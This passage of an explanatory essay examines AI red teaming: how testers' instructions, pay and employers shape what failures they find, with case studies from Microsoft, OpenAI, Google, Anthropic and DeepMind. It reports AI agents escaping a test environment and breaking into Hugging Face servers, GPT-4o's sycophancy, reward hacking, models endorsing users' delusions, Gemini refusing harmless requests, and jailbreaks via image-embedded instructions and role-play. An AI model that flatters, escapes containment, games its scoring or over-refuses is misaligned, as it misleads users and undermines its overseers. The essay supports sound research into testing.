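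Ten of the 22 reused existing sets of prompts, including the categories of harm that other people had chosen. One complained that a set listing more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Another chose mainly prompts about illegal activities because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. A third, who was building a set of prompts about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

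Their training also influenced how they understood the task. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, while two with a background in language processing treated it as detecting bad content. Nineteen studied only single prompts, even though some failures appear only over several turns of conversation. If a company recruits its red team from the same university departments, employees and academics may well have the same blind spots. Replacing one group with the other would then achieve little, but adding a lawyer or a nurse might help more.

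If the assigned scope narrows what testers try, the log should show many attempts inside the categories listed in the brief and hardly any just outside them. Under an open brief, employees who had only been following instructions would try a wider range of attacks, while employees who know too much about the defences would keep testing those defences.

### How much the instructions can change

In psychology, a framing effect occurs when the way someone presents a problem changes how people respond to it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, investigated whether the instructions given to red teamers have this effect. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 of which were automated. The instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, whether they defined harm, and the time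 allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories.

Feffer and colleagues then ran simulations with AI models as the attackers. They took instructions from five real exercises for human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three areas of risk (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the area, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed also named one way of causing it.

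A single attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them through repeated attempts against each of five target models, which gave 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the answers out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success. After some technical failures, 20,812 attacks remained for the analysis. The success rates varied with the instructions:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
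|---|---|
| Names a broad area of risk | 18.3% |
| Names a subcategory | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines harm | 15.1% |
| No definition of harm | 18.7% |

The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7%, and worst for autonomy and physical harm. One heavily guarded target gave harmful answers to 13.9% of attacks when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but to 5.3% when they named a specific harm, probably because the specific requests triggered its refusals.

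Feffer and colleagues also compared the effect of the instructions with that of the choice of target model. Switching the area of risk typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching the target. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%. They conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't be used to certify that a model is free of harms the instructions didn't cover. The main patterns held when they repeated the simulations with a more advanced proprietary model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

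An apparent difference between employees and outsiders could therefore come from their instructions. In the simulations, attacks succeeded about 50% more often when the instructions included examples. If a company gave its employees a policy document full of definitions and gave outsiders a few worked examples, the outsiders might succeed that much more often even if both groups were equally skilled.

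That figure is only a rough guide. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, and Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove them separately, so some other feature of those sets may have made the difference. Their full statistical model, including the choice of target, explained only about 10% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. More importantly, the study measured how often attackers succeeded, not how many classes of failure they found, and the attackers were AI models. People may respond differently. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which expertise affected how people interpreted and questioned a problem's framing, so experienced employees might depend less on the wording than a language model does.

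Measuring the effect in people would require giving both kinds of brief to both groups. Here is an invented result, in classes of failure found during the same number of hours:

| | Company's list of harms | Open brief |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 6 | 14 |
| Outsiders | 7 | 16 |

If a company gave its employees the list and outsiders the open brief, it would see only that employees found 6 classes and outsiders found 16, and it might conclude that outsiders find ten more. When both groups get the same brief, the gap is one or two classes. In this example, the company could get most of the benefit of hiring outsiders by giving its employees the open brief.

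### Pressure from managers and deadlines

Red teaming often starts late in development, when a serious finding is most disruptive to the company because it can mean expensive changes and a late launch. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes happened just before public release.

A tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that, at the start of one exercise, his boss implied the team should not be too harsh on the defenders. By the fifth day, the boss was hinting that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another outsourced tester's team got a weather prediction system to produce false disaster reports, which the leadership at first thought might help promote the product on social media. When the team also showed that it could pause the sensors, and that the defenders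 could not repair the underlying weakness, several leaders hinted to the tester that his approach was "unsustainable".

Both men worked for contractors, so their experiences are mainly evidence about contracted testers. The in-house interviewees described milder conflicts. At the fashion company, early results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, and colleagues joked that the red team and the product director were always on opposite sides. The red teamer at the e-commerce company said her employer put shareholders first and aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in the industry, since regulators would go after the worst one.

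These pressures act at different stages. A tester who expects an angry reaction may avoid a subject, and an order to stop halfway through prevents further findings. A hint that the defenders should win encourages testers to leave findings out of the report, and a policy of staying just ahead of the worst competitor leaves known faults unfixed. Resisting these pressures can be hard when the defenders are more numerous and more senior, as in one government project where six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

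Interviews like these show that the mechanism exists, but not how many failures were missed or how often managers behave this way. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Companies also have reason to want to know about faults, because one that users discover after release can cost more than a delay.

The organiser could detect some of the effect by comparing the log with the report. They could check whether failures in the log are missing from the report, whether someone has lowered the failures' severity ratings, and whether attempts on a subject stop suddenly after a success. Avoidance is much harder to detect, because the log looks the same whether a tester avoided a sensitive subject or never thought of it. Letting testers submit findings without going through their managers might separate the two explanations, since it should make testers less afraid but would not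 give them new ideas.

### Evidence from pollution audits

Stronger evidence on incentives comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. For 233 randomly selected factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

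Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings lay just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

Because the factories in the new system were chosen at random, the difference almost certainly came from the reform. But the experiment can't show which part mattered most, since random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together.

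The closest parallel in AI to the factories' auditors is a contracted tester whom the developer selects, pays and may not hire again. Employees also depend on the company for their income, but they usually report to colleagues who need to know about faults, whereas the auditors' readings went to a regulator whom the factories had reason to mislead. A company also can't replace an employee with someone more lenient as quickly as a factory can replace an auditor, although a manager can still hold up an employee's promotion or move them to another team.

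The task is different too. An auditor who wants to please a client only has to write down a lower number. A red team's report covers many conversations that require judgement, so it is easier for testers to play down a failure, honestly or dishonestly, and harder for anyone to prove that they did. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence that payment can distort reporting, and its results suggest that better reports can lead to more repairs. It provides little evidence about whether payment stops testers from looking for failures or recognising them. The 80% figure should not be applied to an AI company's employees.

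### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also worry about the consequences of speaking to outsiders. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the first news report, in the *Wall Street Journal* on October 1, said the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

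OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the researchers had breached trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had done.

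Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI models can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

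Public information doesn't show which account is right. A company can have legitimate reasons to punish leaks, and developers would give outside evaluators less access if they couldn't trust the people who deal with those evaluators. But under either account, the dismissals could affect reporting. The researchers wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Because OpenAI has refused to be more specific, other employees have to guess what they may share, and those who are unsure may tell an outside evaluator less than the rules allow.

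It is not known whether this has happened. The letter describes the researchers' concern about their former colleagues but gives no count of withheld findings, and the dispute was not about a red team that had missed something. If the dismissals do have a chilling effect, it should appear first in reporting, as a growing difference between what employees record internally and what they tell outsiders. It could later affect what they choose to investigate.

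### Outsiders' incentives

Testers outside the company also respond to rewards. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and list twelve that offered money and two that relied on other incentives. A prize for the most successful attacks encourages people to repeat what already works, and a fixed fee per task rewards crowdworkers for finishing quickly. Contracted testers may want another contract, which gives them a reason to please the same managers that employees have reason to please.

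Independent researchers are free of that pressure but need publishable results. One participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* disliked rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little to the technology, although testing a known weakness may require patient rewriting. Another pointed out that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", since a model may respond to a dangerous request with wrong or fictional instructions. A researcher who counts such answers as successes has a more impressive paper but gives the developer a longer list of failures that may not matter.

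Employees' incentives tend to make them leave failures out of a report, while independent researchers' incentives can lead them to exaggerate. Judges who don't know who found each failure can correct for some of the exaggeration, but they can't recover findings that testers never recorded. If a company pays employees a salary and outsiders a bounty for each accepted failure, differences between their results may partly reflect how they were paid.

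## What in-house teams have found and missed

Companies seldom publish logs that would show whether their staff never looked for a failure, looked and missed it, or found it but were overruled. The best public evidence is a few accounts that companies have written about their own testing, including two about failures that reached users.

### What Microsoft's team found in 100 products

Microsoft has published the fullest account of an in-house team at work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations the team had carried out by October 2024. Microsoft officially set up the team in 2018 to look for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. As the company added chatbots and assistants to its products, the team increasingly tested for harmful content as well.

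Microsoft's AI red team only looks for problems. Product teams fix them, and other colleagues run the standard safety benchmarks, so the red teamers are less likely to judge defences they designed themselves. They start each operation by asking what harm the product could do where people will use it, then work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. They play ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it.

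The paper presents five cases in detail:

| Product | What the team tested for | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads text and images | Help with illegal activities | Usually refused typed requests, but often complied when the instructions were in an image |
| Advanced language model | Use in automated scams | The team built a prototype that could talk to victims aloud |
| Chatbot | Replies to users in distress | None |
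| Image generator | Gender stereotypes | Four sample images, but no failure rate |
| Video-processing app | Conventional security holes | An outdated component that could expose internal resources |

Microsoft's paper is good evidence that employees can look beyond technical attacks. To test the image generator, they wrote prompts that mentioned jobs but not gender, generated 50 images from each and labelled the people by hand. But the published results are thinnest for the two cases that depend most on social judgement. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish, and the paper doesn't count the kinds of failure the team found or compare its work with an outside group's, so it gives little evidence of how much the team missed.

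Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that in several operations, neither the red teamers nor a language model could assess how dangerous an answer was, so the team asked subject specialists. They are also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to distressed users.

Language is another limit. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The final stage of training was only in English, but the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues say researchers still need to check whether this holds for languages with less written material. They add that translating the attacks would not be enough, because what counts as harm also depends on politics and culture. They leave open how to adapt red teaming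 to other cultures, and suggest public projects that draw on people from many backgrounds.

### What inside access reveals

Employees can test a model while it is still changing. For its Phi-3 models, Microsoft alternated between red teaming and repairs until the models withstood a wide range of attacks. Outsiders who receive only the finished version can't find faults in time for those repairs or tell whether a particular repair caused a new fault.

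Staff can also remove a model's defences. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, summarises the tests that developers published for their main models. Anthropic tested versions of Claude Opus 4.7 that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often. When an ordinary version refuses a question about biological weapons, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. If the model has the knowledge, someone may later find a way past the refusal.

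Other tests require a company's internal records, so outsiders could not have built them without access. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to investigate 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, and also gave it 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day. Anthropic searched transcripts of its model's work for failures, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

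Knowing how a product is built helps too. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teams that test only the model will probably miss faults in the filters, databases and cloud services around it. In one operation, Microsoft's team combined several techniques to discover a product's internal functions, run them and extract private user data.

However, the team discovered those functions by attacking the product and found the outdated video component by scanning the app from the outside. A skilled outsider with permission to attack might have found both. The team also reports that simple attacks often work as well as mathematical ones that require full access to a model. Some of what in-house teams find may therefore depend more on time, skill and permission than on inside knowledge.

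### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

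The company had checked the update in several ways before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
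| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also used internal and external red teams, but only for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether a red team tested this update, so the case is mainly about the company's wider review process.

OpenAI's automated tests missed the sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o because nobody had designed a test for it. The experts who tried the model had discussed that risk for some time, but in this round none of them explicitly reported it, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their vague unease and the good test results, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

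Shared culture is a poor explanation for this miss, because OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and some of its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. That research was not yet part of the release process, and the people deciding on the release had no measurement of sycophancy.

A narrow view of how people used ChatGPT may have contributed. OpenAI says that people had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Outsiders who used the model that way might have known better what to test. Yet the users in the trial did not report the problem either. Nobody had asked them to look for faults, and people who enjoy flattery may well rate flattering answers highly.

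OpenAI's inside access was most useful in finding the cause of the model's flattery, which an outside tester could have detected but not explained. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

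Hindsight makes the testers' comment that the model seemed slightly off look more decisive than it was, so this case doesn't show that companies should always trust uneasy testers. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year. The comment would have been a strong warning if testers had made it only about this update, but a poor guide if they had made it about every one. OpenAI's account doesn't include what testers said about the other updates.

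The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over a behavioural problem even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and give feedback. The first two changes would make better use of what employees already notice or know, and the volunteers might notice things employees don't.

### Google's image generator

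In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could create images of people. Three weeks later it paused the feature because some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures. It also wanted the feature to show people of various ethnicities when a user asked for football players, for example. But the tuning didn't account for requests where variety was plainly wrong, including some about particular historical or cultural settings. The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests.

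Raghavan's account doesn't show whether employees never looked for these failures, looked and missed them, or noticed them and were overruled. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned but didn't describe the testing before its launch. He also wrote that the excessive caution developed "over time". If some of it developed after the launch, testers before the launch could not have found it in the version they had.

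The explanation fits a team that concentrated on one kind of mistake and neglected its opposite. Someone checking whether a request for football players produces enough variety has no reason to ask for people from a particular century. A historian might have thought to try that sooner, but so might any employee told to look for cases where variety was inappropriate. Without the original instructions and logs, nobody outside Google can tell whether the cause was a cultural blind spot or a narrow assignment.

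### Why public failures are a biased sample

Both cases became public because the failures reached many users. When employees catch a fault before release, the company usually fixes it without an announcement, so a collection of public failures leaves out most of the faults that employees caught.

Here is an invented example of two companies whose models each reach the public with ten faults:

| | Company A | Company B |
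|---|---|---|
| Faults before testing | 100 | 12 |
| Faults employees caught | 90 | 2 |
| Faults left at release | 10 | 10 |
| Share of faults caught | 90% | 17% |

If users find and publicise all ten faults left in each model, the two in-house teams look equally bad, although Company A's team had caught a far larger share of its model's faults.

The public also sees only certain kinds of failure. Anyone can recognise excessive flattery or an absurd picture and share a screenshot, whereas a subtle mistake in medical advice may harm people without becoming news. Public use also exposes rare faults that employees are unlikely to encounter. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, employees who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it,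 but 500 million conversations would produce about 5,000 examples. The public's discovery of such a fault would be little evidence that employees had a blind spot.

Companies' own accounts favor their successes. None of Microsoft's five case studies, for example, focuses on a fault that its team missed and users later found. Nobody outside the companies knows how many successes and failures go unpublished, so a miss rate can't be calculated from the published ones.

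### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. The exchange is close to a natural experiment because the two groups of testers shared a profession and much of a culture but had different employers. If blind spots come from that shared culture, a rival's staff should find little that the company's own testers missed. They should find more if the blind spots come from employees' inside knowledge or from the scope each company assigns.

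OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 follow the right instruction when instructions conflict, resist jailbreaks, invent facts or scheme. The Claude models protected hidden instructions about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models, or slightly better. They resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests designed to provoke invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more errors.

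Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, the company used AI agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations and built other scenarios by hand. Another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including ones about bioweapons and terrorist attacks. All the models sometimes flattered users, and some conversations ended with a model, most often Claude Opus 4 or GPT-4.1, endorsing a simulated user's delusions.

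OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures in Anthropic's tests, so the tests did not simply favour Anthropic's own products. But OpenAI seems to have learned of few new kinds of failure. It says the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that its own tests had already shown the relative strength of its reasoning models. It names three areas outside its usual priorities: spirituality and gratitude, bizarre behaviour, and whistleblowing. It presents the results there mainly as reassurance that its models behave well in unusual situations.

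This suggests that the two companies' staff had similar ideas about what to test, which fits the shared-culture explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI had a reason to say it already knew about its weaknesses and had not published a list of them beforehand. Agreement between two similar groups also can't show what both missed.

OpenAI's red teamers had developed one set of attack conversations by looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and the company replayed them unchanged against Claude. The Claude models did well, but OpenAI cautioned that they might have other weaknesses that these conversations did not test.

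The companies' access to each other's models also differed. Both relaxed some of their models' safeguards, but OpenAI tested Claude through the public API, the interface for software developers. Some of Anthropic's tests required writing the beginning of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do. Anthropic's testing software may also have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, and VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out o3-pro because it was incompatible with that software. Claude models did much of the scoring, so the results could be missing failures that those models tended to overlook.

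The exchange mostly compared two companies' tests, many of them automated, and OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison.

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's AI again. The Information reported on the plan in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026), relying on a summary of other reporting, wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

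Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A rival's testers could learn a model's weaknesses and trade secrets, or use its answers to train a cheaper competitor. A written warning from a rival could also increase a company's legal liability if it released the model anyway. These arguments are about incentives and aren't evidence of why this deal failed, but they imply that a company can more easily keep a warning private when it comes from an employee than from a rival.

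### How much companies disclose about their tests

Readers can tell who discovered which failures only if the company reports each group's findings separately. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises from the early years of chatbots, including those on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. It found no standard for what to disclose. Only three of the six had published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those three had released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Organisers usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay for crowdworkers but not for experts.

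Companies sometimes had good reasons to say nothing, since publishing a working attack or a security weakness could help criminals. But they could report that an outsider had found a type of failure without explaining how to cause it. The paper proposes questions for organisers, including how many team members come from inside and outside the company, what incentives they have and what blind spots the team might have.

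By mid-2026, the leading developers disclosed more about who had tested their models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety testing, names outside evaluators including the specialist organisations SecureBio and Irregular and US and UK government institutes. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 lists Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests separately from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. The Future of Life Institute also lists outside testing of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in several areas of risk.

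These descriptions still leave gaps. The summary of Anthropic's biological and chemical tests mentions nine biology experts and two chemistry experts but not who employed them. More importantly, most of the tests measure whether a model has a dangerous ability, so a score from an outside institute adds to the evidence about that ability but doesn't show whether the institute found a fault that employees had missed.

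DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, four of the nine companies that the institute graded, published no details of tests for biological or chemical risks on their main models. Their staff may have run such tests privately, so the lack of published results does not prove a blind spot.

Social harms receive less attention even from companies that publish a lot. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developer reports from model releases with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

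That pattern could mean that employees overlooked social harms, or that they tested for them and the company published nothing. Reuel and colleagues' interviews with developers lend some support to the second explanation. Developers gave low priority to disclosures about matters such as data sources and labour unless these helped sell the product or met a legal requirement.

Companies also say little about how their staff look for unfamiliar risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for open-ended internal red teaming. The developer had described a strong network of expert testers who could spot new abilities early, but it had not committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk or explained its testers' methods and expertise. The score reflects what the company had put in writing, so its testers may have done more.

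New laws in California, New York and Illinois should make some of this information more consistent. They require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company could meet the requirement on third-party involvement by naming its evaluators and describing their tests, without listing the failures that outsiders found first.

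Outside evaluators could fill the gap with their own reports if they were free to publish them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* covered a Reuters investigation into the companies' efforts to control what evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information. When a developer can control what evaluators publish, readers of a report with no new failures can't tell whether the evaluators found none or the developer removed them.

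## What paid crowds find

More information is public about red teaming by paid crowds than by in-house teams, largely because Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from an exercise it ran between November 2021 and June 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes that exercise step by step. The models tested are long obsolete, but the paper shows how recruitment, pay and instructions influence what a crowd finds.

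### From recruitment to rating

Anthropic recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. It asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave them a few example topics and told them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Workers decided for themselves what was harmful, and they briefly described their plan in writing before each conversation.

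After every message, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to cause a failure. Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless an answer is. Most conversations ended within four turns. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Five conversations made up one paid task. The assistant had twelve versions, which differed in size and safety measures, and workers didn't know which one they were attacking.

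Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Anthropic then had three freelancers review each of 1,000 conversations, rate its success on the same scale and choose up to two of 20 labels for the type of harm. The attacker and reviewers often disagreed about success. Their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker was also left out, so some of the disagreement was between attackers and reviewers.

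### Why more workers did not mean more variety

About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. If the work had been split evenly among those 50 and evenly among the other 274, two randomly chosen attacks would come from the same person as often as if 77 people had each done an equal share. The real figure is lower than 77 because the work within each group was also uneven.

The pay scheme probably made the attacks more repetitive. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task and could finish at least two tasks an hour, so faster workers earned more. Some wrote a template that asked for an insulting word for a certain group, beginning with a certain letter, and then changed only the group and the letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, such a template would yield 520 attacks that all test whether the model will supply insults.

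The paper attributes the repeated templates to workers' incentive to finish quickly. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't count the templates or test the explanation. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour, so they had less reason to rush. The published data show which platform each worker came from, so researchers could check whether the freelancers repeated themselves less, though the comparison would be weak with only 17 of them.

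The workers also had similar backgrounds. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic, and nobody reported being under 25. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. The survey was anonymous, so Anthropic couldn't link the answers to the attacks, and nobody can tell from the data whether a more representative crowd would have tried other attacks.

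In the reviewed sample, the most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were much rarer. The workers were asked to elicit obnoxious and offensive answers, so this pattern may reflect the instructions as much as the workers. The crowd sometimes tried other kinds of attack. Anthropic found 916 attempts to extract personal information and a small group of clever attempts to obtain misinformation, and reviewers often had to use the label "other".

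The workers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Spending another $60,000 on the same platform with the same instructions would probably have produced many more insults but few new kinds of failure.

### What Anthropic's staff found and the crowd did not

Anthropic's employees also tested the models informally and found a type of attack missing from the crowd's data. When they asked a model to play a malevolent character, its tendency to be helpful led it to produce harmful and offensive text. This is rare direct evidence of employees finding an attack that a large group of outsiders missed.

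However, the two groups worked under different conditions. The staff found the role-play attack on a model trained with human feedback, and only about a fifth of the crowd's attacks targeted that kind of model. Employees could also keep working on a promising idea without losing money. Anthropic didn't publish a log of the staff's attempts or a list of what only the crowd found, so the example can't show which group found more.

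The crowd workers also never asked for a malicious program, although the models had learned partly from Python code. In 2022, many workers may not have known that a chatbot could write programs. An employee who knew what was in the training data would have had an obvious reason to try. Anthropic had chosen to prescribe little in order to encourage creativity, but one extra sentence about code in the instructions might have closed the gap.

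### Assigning the target

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in *STAR*. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. For each conversation, software generated random instructions that specified which rule to get the model to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group defined by race, gender or both. Testers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before they started.

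Google DeepMind paid testers at least the local living wage, and it paid for their time instead of for completed conversations, so they had no reason to hurry. It also encouraged them to continue each conversation for 10 to 15 turns, and the average conversation lasted about 16.

To compare the results with those of less structured exercises, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each and had a computer sort them into 20 clusters by meaning. One of the other exercises was Anthropic's, and another was a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. These are some of the largest differences:

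| Theme | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON contest | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Passwords and personal or financial data | 3% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Racism and gender bias | 6% | 3% | 42% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% |

The *STAR* testers mostly kept to the subjects in their instructions. Testers in the two open-ended exercises also favoured certain subjects, even though nobody had assigned those subjects. *STAR* concludes that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than detailed ones.

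The published counts support that conclusion, but they don't show that detailed instructions give broader coverage. The Gini-Simpson index, which is higher when findings are more varied, is 0.88 for Anthropic's crowd, 0.90 for DEF CON and 0.86 for *STAR*. Assigning targets appears to have moved the search to other subjects without widening it overall, but this is uncertain because the exercises used different models and people, and the clustering can reflect differences in a model's style as well as in what testers asked.

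Within the chosen subjects, random assignment had the clear advantage of spreading the attacks evenly across most groups, though the researchers couldn't recruit enough people from a few, such as Asian men. This spread let them see that the model's failures depended on combinations of race and gender. Exploratory tests suggested that the model was more likely to produce hate speech and stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, which separate tests for race and gender would not have revealed. A crowd that picks its own targets might not test each combination often enough to show such a pattern.

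### Instructions and identity

The same study tested whether it matters who the testers are. Google DeepMind planned for members of the targeted group to carry out half of the attacks about that group, and for other people to carry out the rest. It varied the identity of the raters too:

| | Members of the group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
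| Conversations rated as hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Conversations rated as stereotyping | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant on its own. For both rules together, members of the group saw a violation in 45% of conversations and other raters in 39%, a difference that was also significant. (The paper's main text gives the figure for other raters as 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) Members objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other raters were more likely to accept a conversation because the model had added a disclaimer.

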